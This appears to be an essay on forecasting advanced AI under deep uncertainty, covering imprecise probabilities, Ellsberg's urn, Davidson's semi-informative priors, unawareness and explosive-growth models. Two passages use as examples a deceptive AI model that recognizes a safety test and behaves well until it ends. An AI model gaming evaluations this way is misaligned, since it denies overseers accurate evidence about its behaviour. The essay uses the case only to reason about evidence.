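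His example of the second was whether Alzheimer's disease will have a cure in 70 years. Something unforeseen will probably affect the answer. If a person expects most surprises to make a cure easier, she should raise her credence, and if she expects most to make it harder, she should lower it. If she can't say which is more likely, she can leave her credence at, say, 50% and expect it to be very different in 35 years. The same reasoning would let somebody who expects to be surprised about AI keep her estimate, though she shouldn't be very attached to it.

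Sir Percy's best reply was that he didn't want to maximize expected utility. He imagined a coin that might be weighted, with a probability of heads somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. He could pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1.10 on heads, or the same for tails. He judged each bet by the worst probability in the range. For heads that is 0.4, which gives

0.4 × $1.10 − $0.50 = −$0.06,

so he refused. He refused the bet on tails for the same reason, but would happily take both together and collect a certain 10 cents. No single credence in heads would lead a person who maximizes expected winnings to refuse both bets, so his choices were at least a consistent alternative to having one.

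Soares objected that this policy is cautious about one kind of uncertainty and reckless about the rest. In one game he described, someone following it would accept a gamble that loses $1,000 in 99% of cases, because its odds are known. He also imagined a tennis match that has already finished, which a player named Anabel has either won or lost. A person might decide that the right credence in her victory is either 0 or 1, without knowing which. Someone who then judges every bet by the worse of the two will refuse to bet on either player, even when offered odds of a billion to one.

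The tennis example is convincing against Sir Percy's policy when the range runs from 0 to 1. It is weaker against narrower ranges, and refuting one alternative doesn't prove that everyone needs a precise number. A manager who can spend £1 million to prevent a loss of £50 million needs to judge only whether the chance of the loss is above 2%, not whether it is 3% or 30%. A long enough series of choices with different thresholds would narrow her opinion, as in the urn example, but most people never face such a series.

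Refusing a bet doesn't show that a person has no credence, either. A commenter on Soares's post imagined tossing a coin and looking at the result without showing it to anyone. Another person can reasonably be 50% confident of heads, but if she offers to take either side of a bet, the commenter will choose the side that wins. Soares similarly distinguished bets offered by con artists, who probably know something their victims don't, from the bets people make with nature whenever they act. An outsider who won't bet with an AI company's staff about their next model may simply suspect that they know more.

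Soares's posts were mostly about coins and tennis, but the argument later entered the debate over AI. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) that the idea of Knightian uncertainty captures much of what keeps rationalists (as people in the community around LessWrong call themselves) and others from communicating effectively about AI. He had mixed feelings about the label, because it implies that people can't reduce the uncertainty or break it into parts.

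### What Nielsen was willing to exclude

Michael Nielsen had made a simpler case for probabilities in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay. He took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and he considered a future at least partly predictable if people think some possibilities are more likely than others. Before the 1996 American election, for example, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to consider it very likely. Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to say that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by superintelligent machines, though he granted that they might be much less reliable than earlier predictions.

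He gave no figures for AI, but he described several things that even a dominant AI probably couldn't do. Faster-than-light signals would allow communication with the past, so they are very likely impossible. In 1982, physicists used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A forecaster can give very low probabilities to all of these feats without knowing how the AI works or what its goals are.

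This refutes the claim that nothing about such a future has a well-founded probability. But most people are more interested in what a superintelligence will do within the limits of physics than in whether it will copy quantum states. Nielsen was much less sure about that, and wrote that social, political and economic forecasts are already hard within existing society.

### A number from almost no information

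In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to forecast when AGI, defined as in the urn example, would arrive, while ignoring nearly everything people know about AI. He worked for Open Philanthropy, which funded research on risks from AI. He asked what someone should believe if she had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort researchers were making and that they had not yet built AGI.

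In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Let *p* be the probability that she gives to success in the first year. After *n* years of failure, her probability for the next year is

1 / (1/*p* + *n*).

If *p* is 1/300, it is as if she had begun with one success in 300 imaginary years. After 70 real failures she has one success in 370 years, so the chance for the next year is 1/370. The chance of failing again in each of the following ten years is

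369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379.

Everything cancels except 369/379, or about 97.4%, which leaves a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years. The table gives the results for other values of *p*, again after 70 years of failure.

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

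The top row comes from a rule of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who expressed complete ignorance by treating every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average of these chances is 1/2. Davidson rejected this starting point because it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years, although ambitious projects almost never succeed so quickly.

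He looked at other difficult projects to find a better value for *p*. Eleven major advances in science and technology had taken a median of 75 years. An unsolved mathematical conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. He preferred values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central guess. But he called all his arguments for these values "fairly weak" and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

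With *p* = 1/300, Davidson's calculation from the end of 2020 gave a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The figure rose to 8% when he counted researchers' working years as trials, and to 15% when he counted increases in computing power, because both were growing quickly. He weighted the different versions by intuition and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

The calculation shows that a person can get from very little information to a coherent forecast with every assumption stated. But it leaves out how close the field has come to AGI, which is the most important evidence. A field one small fix away from AGI and a field that had achieved nothing since 1956 would get the same probability if they had put in the same effort for the same time. If the trials are calendar years, each year without AGI lowers the forecast, even a year in which AI systems improve enormously. Davidson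 listed this omission among his framework's weaknesses, and in 2021 he thought it made his near-term forecasts too high because the best systems were then far from AGI. It can also make a forecast too low once systems have improved. He meant the result as a prior, a starting point to adjust with other evidence, so it would be a mistake to treat 2.6% as a current forecast for the next ten years.

In the forum discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson said that his 8% would fall to about 4% if there was still no AGI by the end of 2028. He also conceded that knowing about the failures so far might have influenced his choice of *p*, which would have made his range too low. Another participant pointed out that the same prior should also work for mind reading or for medicine that extends life indefinitely, and Davidson agreed. This follows from ignoring the details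 of AI, and it shows that the number has little to do with AI in particular.

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the model with diagrams. A commenter on its LessWrong version called the approach "useless" because there is no clear first trial and therefore no sensible probability for it. This objection is a little too strong, since few people in 1956 could reasonably have been 99% sure of success within a year, so some values of *p* are worse than others. But the table shows that the answer depends mainly on *p*, and the evidence for *p* is thin.

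### Dividing ignorance into equal shares

Giving each possibility an equal probability helps no more with AI than with the urn of unknown objects, because the result depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about how advanced AI will turn out may divide the outcomes into good and bad and give each a half. But she could also divide them into extinction, bad survival and good survival, and give each a third. The probability of a bad outcome, including extinction, would then be two thirds instead of a half, even though she knows no more than before.

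She could also count the survivors, from none to about eight billion, and treat each number as equally likely. Extinction would be only one of these possibilities, so its probability would be about one in eight billion. A pessimist could instead divide extinction into a hundred different causes, treat each as being as likely as survival, and make extinction nearly certain.

Laplace's rule has the same weakness. Its answer depends on the length of a trial, which is an arbitrary choice and shouldn't affect when anyone expects AGI. Davidson found that the rule gives a 91% chance of AGI in the first ten years if a trial lasts one year, 83% if it lasts two years, and 99% if it lasts a month.

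Nielsen's definition has the same problem, because whether a person gives all the possibilities equal probabilities depends on how she lists them.

Ramsey's followers can answer that they ask only for a person's credences to be consistent, and never promised to derive a number from ignorance. If she gives a bad outcome a probability of both a half and two thirds, a bookmaker will take her money, but she may choose either figure or another one. They can add that nobody is completely ignorant about AI. Anyone who understands the word "extinction" knows that it requires the death of every person on Earth, which is a reason to treat it differently from "bad survival" even before she learns anything about computers.

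To repair his model, Davidson suggested choosing *p* to match a judgment about a fixed period, such as a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years, instead of starting from equal ignorance. If a trial lasts a year, *p* must then be 1/181, and if it lasts a month, 1/2161. Both give a chance of about 5.3% for the first ten years. The length of a trial no longer matters, but only because someone has already judged the chance over 20 years to be 10%.

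On this reply, a person can always give a number, but it may come mostly from her own judgment. Bayesians usually add that the starting point matters less as evidence accumulates, since people who begin with different credences but see the same data should move closer together. This happens quickly with coins, which anyone can toss a thousand times in an afternoon, but slowly with AGI if the only data are years of failure. If one person starts with *p* = 1/100 and another with *p* = 1/1000, their estimates differ by a factor of ten at first, about six after 70 years of failure, and two after 800. Better evidence, such as tests of what AI systems can do, could bring them together sooner, but only if they agreed on what the tests meant.

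More evidence also helps only if the two people have considered the right possibilities. *Presbyter takes Knight*, an editorial about insurance, finds Bayesian methods good enough for forecasting and decisions even when liability claims change in ways that have no historical precedent. It says the methods can fail only in the choice of sample space, or outcome space. Jaffe sees a similar limit in Bayes' theorem, which requires a probability distribution. Soares would set aside some credence for "something I haven't thought of", but anyone who does this still has to decide how much to set aside and how much of it to count as bad.

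## The case for ranges of probability and for outcomes nobody has listed

Someone who can't tell whether her credence in AGI by 2036 is 3% or 30% could report the whole range instead of a single number. Some philosophers and statisticians think this is the right response to thin evidence, even for someone who knows exactly what she believes. But a range is little help if what happens is something she never thought of, so others have tried to extend probability theory to outcomes nobody has listed.

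### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody will draw one ball at random. A person first chooses between bets I and II, and then between III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
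| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. They seem to want known odds. Bet I wins on exactly 30 balls and bet IV on exactly 60, while the number of winning balls could be anywhere from 0 to 60 for bet II and from 30 to 90 for bet III.

No single set of credences can explain both choices. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's credences in red, black and yellow. If she prefers I to II because it is more likely to win, then *r* > *b*. If she prefers IV to III for the same reason, then *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*, which contradicts *r* > *b*. Dislike of risk can't explain the choices either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing.

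These choices violate one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle. A yellow ball pays the same under I as under II, and the same under III as under IV, so what it pays shouldn't affect either choice. When Ellsberg explained this to people, some changed their answers, but many thought it over and kept them. Savage himself was among those who kept them when Ellsberg last tested him.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal. Later experiments have often found the same pattern, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that some, including work by Binmore and Voorhoeve, suggest it is rarer than people usually think. People might also make these choices because they suspect that whoever is offering a bet on black has filled the urn with yellow balls. A person with precise credences would allow for that possibility too.

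Ellsberg's explanation was that people care about the quality of their information as well as the odds. He called a situation ambiguous if the information is so scanty, unreliable or conflicting that a person has little confidence in any estimate based on it. His examples included the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. He also thought wide disagreement among people's expectations was a sign of ambiguity. Forecasts of advanced AI have all of these features.

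### Belief as a set of probabilities

An imprecise probability represents a person's belief with a set of probability functions instead of one. Each function gives complete and consistent credences. Philosophers sometimes compare the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The person believes whatever all the members agree on and has no settled view where they differ.

For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a third, but they give black anything from 0 to two thirds and yellow the rest. They all agree that "black or yellow" is twice as likely as red, but disagree about whether black is more likely than red. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest probability, as Sir Percy did with his coin, will choose I over II (a third against 0) and IV over III (two thirds against a third), which is the usual pattern.

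The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce defended sets of probabilities as a way to respect the evidence. Joyce distinguished the balance of evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much there is). A coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and a coin nobody has ever tossed might both get a credence of 0.5 in heads. Joyce would give the first a set of probabilities close to 0.5 and the second a set running from 0 to 1.

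Defenders of precise credences reply that they can also represent this difference, by how easily a credence changes with new evidence. For someone who starts with Laplace's rule, one head from the previously untossed coin raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.67, while one more head from the familiar coin raises it only to about 0.505. This is a good reply about learning, but it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin today, since both bets have the same expected value.

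Sets of probabilities can also describe a person who can't choose between two options but doesn't consider them equally good. Suppose she is offered a ticket that pays if AGI arrives and a ticket that pays on a draw from an urn. If she is truly indifferent, adding a penny to one prize should make her prefer that ticket. If she is undecided, the penny will probably make no difference. The interviewer in the urn procedure can therefore use the penny to test whether he has found a precise credence or only a range over which she is undecided.

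Even when two events each have a precise probability, the probability that both happen can be a range if nobody knows how the events are related. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to AGI by 2036 and 50% to a major war by then, but has no idea whether either makes the other more likely. The probability of both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. It can't be higher than the smaller figure, and it can't be lower than 10% because the two figures add up to 110% and the probability that at least one happens can't exceed 100%. A forecaster who multiplies the two figures to get 30% has assumed that the events are independent.

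### Walley's marbles

A useful range should narrow as evidence comes in. Walley designed the imprecise Dirichlet model to do this without requiring a list of possible outcomes. If an outcome has occurred *k* times in *n* trials, its probability on the next trial lies between

*k* / (*n* + *s*) and (*k* + *s*) / (*n* + *s*).

The number *s* can be read as a count of imaginary earlier trials with unknown results. The lower limit is calculated as if they were all failures, and the upper limit as if they were all successes. The width of the range is *s*/(*n* + *s*), so it shrinks as the number of real trials, *n*, grows.

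*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) repeats Walley's example of someone who draws marbles from a closed bag and gets blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With *s* = 2, the probability that the next marble is red ranges from 1/8 to 3/8. The formula doesn't use the number of colours in the bag, so dividing blue into light and dark blue wouldn't change the answer for red, as it would if each colour were given an equal share of the probability.

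When there have been no successes, the lower limit is always 0. The upper limit depends on *s*:

| Trials without success | Upper limit, *s* = 2 | Upper limit, *s* = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| 70 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 1000 | 0.002 | 0.23 |

Walley usually set *s* to 1 or 2. The 300 imaginary years in Davidson's central estimate for AGI correspond to *s* = 300. With that value, seventy years of failure would leave the range for the next year almost as wide as at the start. A forecaster who uses ranges therefore still has to judge how fast to learn from the evidence, even though she no longer has to choose a starting probability.

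She might try to avoid this choice as well by allowing every value of *s*, but then she never learns anything. After ten failures, *s* = 990 still gives an upper limit of 0.99, and however long the record, a large enough *s* brings the limit as close to 1 as she likes. Philosophers call this failure to learn belief inertia.

The same thing happens with two rival hypotheses when the set contains every credence in the first, from 0 to 1. Suppose new evidence is 99 times as likely if the first hypothesis is true. A credence of 0.01 rises to 0.5, but a credence of about 0.0001 rises only to 0.01, and the set still runs from 0 to 1. If the set had started at 0.1 to 0.9, the same evidence would have moved it to about 0.92 to 0.999.

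Walley accepted inertia as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and thought that someone with an only slightly less extreme set of probabilities could still learn from evidence. Susanna Rinard argued that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder treats inertia as a more general problem. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise credences avoids it.

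Belief inertia is a serious problem for anyone who says that every probability of an AI catastrophe from 0 to 1 is equally defensible. If they mean it literally, neither a century of safe operation nor a series of narrow escapes should change their mind. Most people who call the risk unknowable would surely change their minds after either, which suggests their real range is narrower.

### Elga's two bets

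The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that a perfectly rational person never has a range of probabilities for a claim. He began with an apparent counterexample. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems silly, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems more sensible.

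Elga then offered two bets on some claim *H*, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 if it is false.

The person knows in advance that she will be offered both bets, cares only about the money and learns nothing between the two offers. Taking both guarantees her $5, so refusing both is a mistake. Someone with a precise credence in *H* won't make that mistake, because bet A looks favourable whenever her credence is below 60% and bet B whenever it is above 40%, and every precise credence meets at least one of these conditions.

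With a range of 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If she may take or leave each bet, as seems natural, then she may leave both. Elga considered telling her to use the midpoint of the range, 45%. That would make a $100 ticket on toothpaste worth exactly $45 to her, which is the kind of false precision the range was meant to avoid.

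Defenders of ranges have made several replies, and Elga accepted one of them. His *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with showing that a person who judges options by their worst expected value can avoid the mistake of refusing both bets by looking ahead. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B, because its worst expected value is negative, and she will end with nothing. If she takes bet A, she will then take bet B, because A alone could lose money and the two together guarantee $5. She therefore takes both. However, following the rule sometimes means paying to avoid relevant information.

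Chandler made a similar point in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*. Bradley and Steele (2014) argued in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's argument relies on assumptions about rationality that are too strong. One can also separate belief from choice and say that a person's evidence may warrant a range of probabilities even if nobody has found a perfect rule for acting on that range.

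Elga's argument does show that a forecaster with a range of probabilities has to consider her decisions together. A government might reject one programme because it helps only if AGI comes soon, and another because it helps only if AGI comes late, although funding both would help in either case. But Elga allowed that two rational people with the same evidence might have different credences. If he is right, each forecaster should have a precise probability for AI catastrophe, but his argument doesn't determine what it should be.

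### White's coin

Another philosopher, Roger White, objected that evidence can widen a range of probability when it should leave the range unchanged. In his example, a person has no idea whether some statement is true, perhaps a claim about the geology of Mongolia, but White knows. He writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side, and paints over the coin so that nobody can tell heads from tails. He tosses it, and it lands with the statement facing up.

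Before the toss, the person's credence in heads was 0.5. Now the coin shows heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so her credence in heads must equal her credence in the statement. If her credence in the statement ranges from 0 to 1, so does her credence in heads. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up. Philosophers call this widening dilation. It is odd because she could have foreseen that either result would make her lose a good estimate.

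Defenders reply that the result is relevant to every committee member except one who gives the statement a probability of exactly 0.5. If the statement appears, a member who is nearly sure it is true should take that as strong evidence of heads, and one who is nearly sure it is false should take it as strong evidence of tails. No member makes a mistake. They move apart because they disagree about what the evidence means. The two results also leave her in different states, even though the range for heads is the same after both, because the members who favour heads after one result favour tails after the other.

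Even with that explanation, a person who expects dilation may prefer not to look at the coin, which is awkward. Similarly, if an AI model behaves well in a safety test and an observer has no idea whether that is because the model is safe or because it recognized the test, seeing the result may leave her less sure what to think than before.

### Small worlds and "something else"

Every probability function in the set covers the same list of outcomes. A set of probabilities therefore suits an urn with unknown proportions better than an urn that might contain anything. Unawareness, where some possible outcomes are missing from the list, is also closer to Vinge's claim, since he thought the world after the Singularity would not fit the categories people use now.

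Savage's theory requires a complete list of the states the world might be in. He illustrated it with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is deciding whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. This is a small world with two states, good and rotten. The list omits details such as the colour of the shell, but none of them affects what the cook should do. AI forecasters also have to use short lists, but they can't be sure, as the cook can, that what they omit is unimportant.

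Richard Ngo, in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, gave examples of how a list of possibilities can fail. Someone who asked 200 years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 would very likely have missed computer science, even after going through every science she knew or could imagine. Someone who asked a century ago whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years might not have considered digital humans or people merged with AIs, who would not clearly count as either human extinction or survival. A question can also rest on a mistake, like asking the weight of phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning things released.

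The usual way to complete a list of possibilities is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", and give it whatever probability the listed ones leave over. But Bayesian updating also requires a person to say how likely the evidence would be if the catch-all were true, and she can hardly know that about a hypothesis she hasn't thought of.

Suppose an AI system behaves strangely in a test. An engineer gives 50% to a bug in the test, 40% to a flaw in the training and 10% to something else. The behaviour then recurs in a second test, a result she thought 10% likely if the first test had a bug and 50% likely if the training was flawed. If "something else" would never have produced this result, the training flaw now has a probability of 80%. If "something else" would certainly have produced it, the training flaw has a probability of 57%, and "something else" has risen to 29%. In both cases,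 the training flaw is four times as likely as the bug. Including "something else" makes her absolute probabilities uncertain but doesn't affect the relative probabilities of the two listed causes.

Walley's model is one way to limit the size of the catch-all. After *n* draws from the bag, the probability that the next marble has a new colour is at most *s*/(*n* + *s*), which is 1/4 after six draws with *s* = 2. Coolen and Augustin developed an alternative model that likewise assumes nothing about the number of possible categories. However, such limits depend on drawing repeatedly from the same bag. If the arrival of superhuman intelligence is like switching to a new bag, a long record without surprises is weak evidence about the next draw.

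Ngo suggested judging the size of the catch-all by the quality of the evidence behind a model, such as how long people have thought about the subject and how many of the model's predictions have come true. This avoids the contradiction of trying to describe what one hasn't thought of. He also noticed a common mistake in reporting the result. Suppose a person gives 60% to extinction, 20% to survival and 20% to possibilities she can't describe. She may say 60% when asked about extinction and 20% when asked about survival, each time adding the unknown part to the side that doesn't bear the burden of proof. Her answers then add up to 80%, and a bookmaker could exploit her. It would be more accurate to put her probability of extinction between 60% and 80%.

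### When the list grows

Sometimes a person learns of a possibility that wasn't on her list. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this called "reverse Bayesianism". In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence eliminates some possibilities, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the old possibilities also keep their relative probabilities when she adds new ones.

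For example, a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the next serious AI disaster will come from deliberate misuse, 30% from an accident and 10% from a military system. She then learns of a fourth source she had never considered and gives it 20%. The other probabilities shrink proportionally, to 48%, 24% and 8%, so misuse is still twice as likely as an accident. The rule doesn't determine the 20%, which she has to get some other way.

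The rule is sensible when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare, but it works less well when the discovery undermines the reasons for the old probabilities. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or deceptive. She expects 90% of honest models and 30% of deceptive ones to pass a test. The model passes, so she thinks honesty is three times as likely as deception. Then it occurs to her for the first time that a deceptive model might recognize the test and behave well until it is over. If she now expects 90% of deceptive models to pass, the result is no longer evidence either way, and she should return to equal probabilities rather than keep the ratio at three to one, as the rule requires.

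A defender of the rule could say that the evaluator has both become aware of a new possibility and learned something about her evidence, and that the rule covers only the change in awareness. This defense saves the rule but makes it less useful, because she must first judge whether the discovery affects the old ratio.

Vinge's idea that minds could merge poses a worse problem for reverse Bayesianism, which is a rule for adding outcomes to a list. His premise about the self implies that people may have to discard some outcomes already on it. A demographer forecasting the population of 2100 could keep the ratio between the probabilities of two possible figures after learning of a new disease, but not after learning that there is no definite way to count people.

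### Unawareness and the value of actions

In 2025 the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a series of online posts that unawareness makes it harder to compare actions as well as to forecast events. He addressed people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time, and who therefore have to compare the total consequences of their options over the whole future. So many of those consequences involve possibilities nobody has conceived of that DiGiovanni thought the estimates should be severely imprecise and usually don't favour one option over another.

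For example, delaying AI research by a year might look beneficial on every outcome a person can list. But if the unlisted outcomes could matter more than all the listed ones together, her range for the overall difference would include both positive and negative values.

A decision-maker can fairly assume that the unknown consequences of acting and of not acting cancel out if she has a reason to think they are symmetrical, as with two identical urns. Having no idea whether they favour acting or not acting isn't such a reason. Treating it as one would mean dividing probability equally out of ignorance again, which caused the earlier problems.

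A different reply rejects ranges of probability. Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, agrees with Elga and therefore isn't troubled by the claim that unawareness leaves impartial altruists with no reason to choose one action rather than another, since that claim depends on ranges. A person with precise credences can nearly always rank her options, but she doesn't necessarily have a good reason for her ranking. Someone else with equally precise credences may rank them the other way, and Elga's argument doesn't show which of them is right.

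DiGiovanni's conclusion also concerns only the sum of all consequences for everyone, which is about the hardest quantity to estimate. A person who wants to prevent deaths from AI over the next ten years has far fewer possibilities to imagine. She can accept his whole argument and still give a fairly narrow range for the probability that a particular event will happen by a particular date.

### Ngo's proposal for talking about AI risk

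People who disagree about how much to allow for the unknown often misunderstand each other's probabilities. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Ngo distinguished people who follow inside view norms, and report the probability their own model of the world implies, from people who follow Knightian norms, and first adjust that probability for gaps in the model that they can't identify. Someone following Knightian norms who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might still put the chance at 10% or 30%, because so much about aliens is unknown.

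Ngo imagined a conversation in which one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 90%, and the other replies that nobody can forecast something so unprecedented with such confidence. The two then argue about how far ahead anyone can predict, so the first person never explains the few plausible ways to survive they see, or why they see so few. Ngo wrote that this kept happening in his own debate with Yudkowsky.

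He recommended making claims that listeners can assess however large an allowance they make for the unknown. Where possible, a speaker should describe her model, for example by saying that she sees few plausible paths to survival, instead of saying that everyone will die. If she makes a claim about the world, she should use words such as "probably" that would remain accurate with a larger or smaller allowance. If she gives a number, she should say whether it includes an allowance for the unknown.

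One commenter doubted this would resolve much, because people such as the economist Tyler Cowen really disagree with Yudkowsky about how to reason about a new technology. Ngo agreed that the philosophical disagreement was deep but wasn't sure it mattered much once people discussed AI in detail. He thought the allowance often has little effect on what to do, since the best plan is usually the one a person's actual models support. That is doubtful for costly and irreversible measures, where the difference between a probability of 90% and one of 20% could easily change the decision.

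Another commenter suggested that speakers should name the circumstances in which their models would fail. A person might say that her 90% assumes AI systems can improve themselves with few resources, and invite questions about what would happen if they can't. Ngo thought this covered only part of the problem. His uncertainty was less about how far AI could improve itself than about whether "self-improvement", as people now think of it, would turn out to be a meaningful idea.

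A further objection concerns the direction of the adjustment. Allowing for the unknown seems to call for a lower estimate of catastrophe, but some commenters pointed out that this depends on what a person expects if her model is wrong. Suppose her model implies a 90% risk and she thinks there is a 20% chance that it is badly mistaken. If she would then fall back on a risk of 10%, her overall estimate is

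0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

If she thinks that people who can't predict a powerful technology are unlikely to control it, she might fall back on 80% instead, which makes the total 88%. Two people can therefore share a model and agree on how likely it is to fail, yet differ by 14 percentage points because they expect different things if it does.

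## Does self-improvement defeat every model of progress?

Anyone who allows that their model may be wrong needs some idea of how. With AI, the main candidate is self-improvement, since past trends may not hold once AI systems do the research that improves them. But equations can describe a quantity that speeds up its own growth, and working through one shows which predictions self-improvement makes unreliable.

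### An equation that reaches infinity

Let *x* be the level of some technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and set it to 1 today. Suppose it grows according to

d*x*/d*t* = *k* · *x*^(1+*e*).

The constant *k* sets the speed at the start, and *e* measures how strongly the technology feeds back into its own growth. If *e* is 0, growth is exponential and *x* doubles at regular intervals. If *e* is negative, improvements get harder to find faster than the better technology helps, so percentage growth slows down. If *e* is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before. When *e* isn't 0, the solution is

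*x* = (1 − *k*·*e*·*t*)^(−1/*e*).

For a positive *e*, the bracket shrinks to zero at *t* = 1/(*k*·*e*), and *x* becomes infinite. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, not Vinge's. The table gives the results when *k* is 0.5 a year.

| *e* | Time for the first doubling | Time until *x* is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 months | 4 years |
| 0.25 | 15 months | 8 years |
| 0.1 | 16 months | 20 years |
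| 0 | 17 months | never |

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years because each takes about 71% as long as the last, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds one. The first doubling hardly differs between the rows, so a forecaster with a short and noisy record could easily mistake a process that reaches infinity in four years for one that never does.

She can still use probabilities, because in an explosive model uncertainty about the feedback becomes uncertainty about the date. Suppose she thinks *e* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Then *x* becomes infinite within *t* years if *e* is at least 2/*t*, which has probability 1 − 4/*t* for any *t* above four. This gives 50% within 8 years, 80% within 20 and 90% within 40.

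No real technology becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before *x* reaches infinity. Near that point, the predicted value of *x* also becomes very sensitive to small errors. After 3.9 years, *x* is 1,600 if *e* is 0.5 but only about 300 if *e* is 0.48. The time at which *x* passes 1,000 changes by less than two months, from 3.87 years to 4.02. A forecaster can therefore predict roughly when the technology will pass a given level, provided the equation still holds at that level, even though she can't predict how advanced it will be on a given day close to the infinite point.

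### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, used an equation of this kind for world population. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted it to 24 estimates covering the years 0 to 1958 and found a feedback exponent of about 1. Under the fitted equation, the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026.

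When the exponent is exactly 1, the population doubles every time the remaining time halves, and the yearly growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left. For 1960, the equation gives growth of about 1.5% from a population of 2.7 billion, which was close to the truth. It stayed roughly accurate for a while, and Willms notes that in 1994, about halfway to doomsday, the real population was higher than the equation predicted. For the start of 2026, it gives more than 200 billion people, about 25 times the actual number.

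This was predictable in 1960. Roughly a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, so even if each had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by only about 25% a year. The equation requires faster growth once fewer than four years remain, so it had to fail by late 2022.

That argument gives only the latest possible date of failure. In fact, population growth peaked in the 1960s because people have fewer children as they become richer, which is called the demographic transition. AI forecasters can look for similar limits, such as the supply of chips and electricity or the time an experiment takes. But a limit may be so high that the model fails long before growth reaches it, or that AI transforms the world first.

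### Roodman's random shocks

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then an economist at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He added random shocks to the growth equation, so the same starting point leads to many possible histories. The model's probability of an explosion by a given year is the share of these histories in which output becomes infinite by then. Roodman (2026) reports that the fit makes an explosion "all but inevitable", with 2047 as the median year. The model also gives a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, according to *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*.

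Most of the historical observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted model's predictions. Only about a fifth should fall there if the spread of the predictions is right, so the model seems to exaggerate the shocks. Because he had fitted the model to these same observations, the result is evidence that one equation can describe most of economic history, which is weaker than evidence that it can predict the next twenty years.

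Recent history is a problem for the model. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world output had accelerated greatly over the previous ten thousand years. His explanation is that a richer world once fed more people, who had more ideas, which made the world richer still. The demographic transition broke this loop because extra output stopped producing extra people. Advanced AI could restore the loop, since a company can spend extra income on chips that run more AI researchers.

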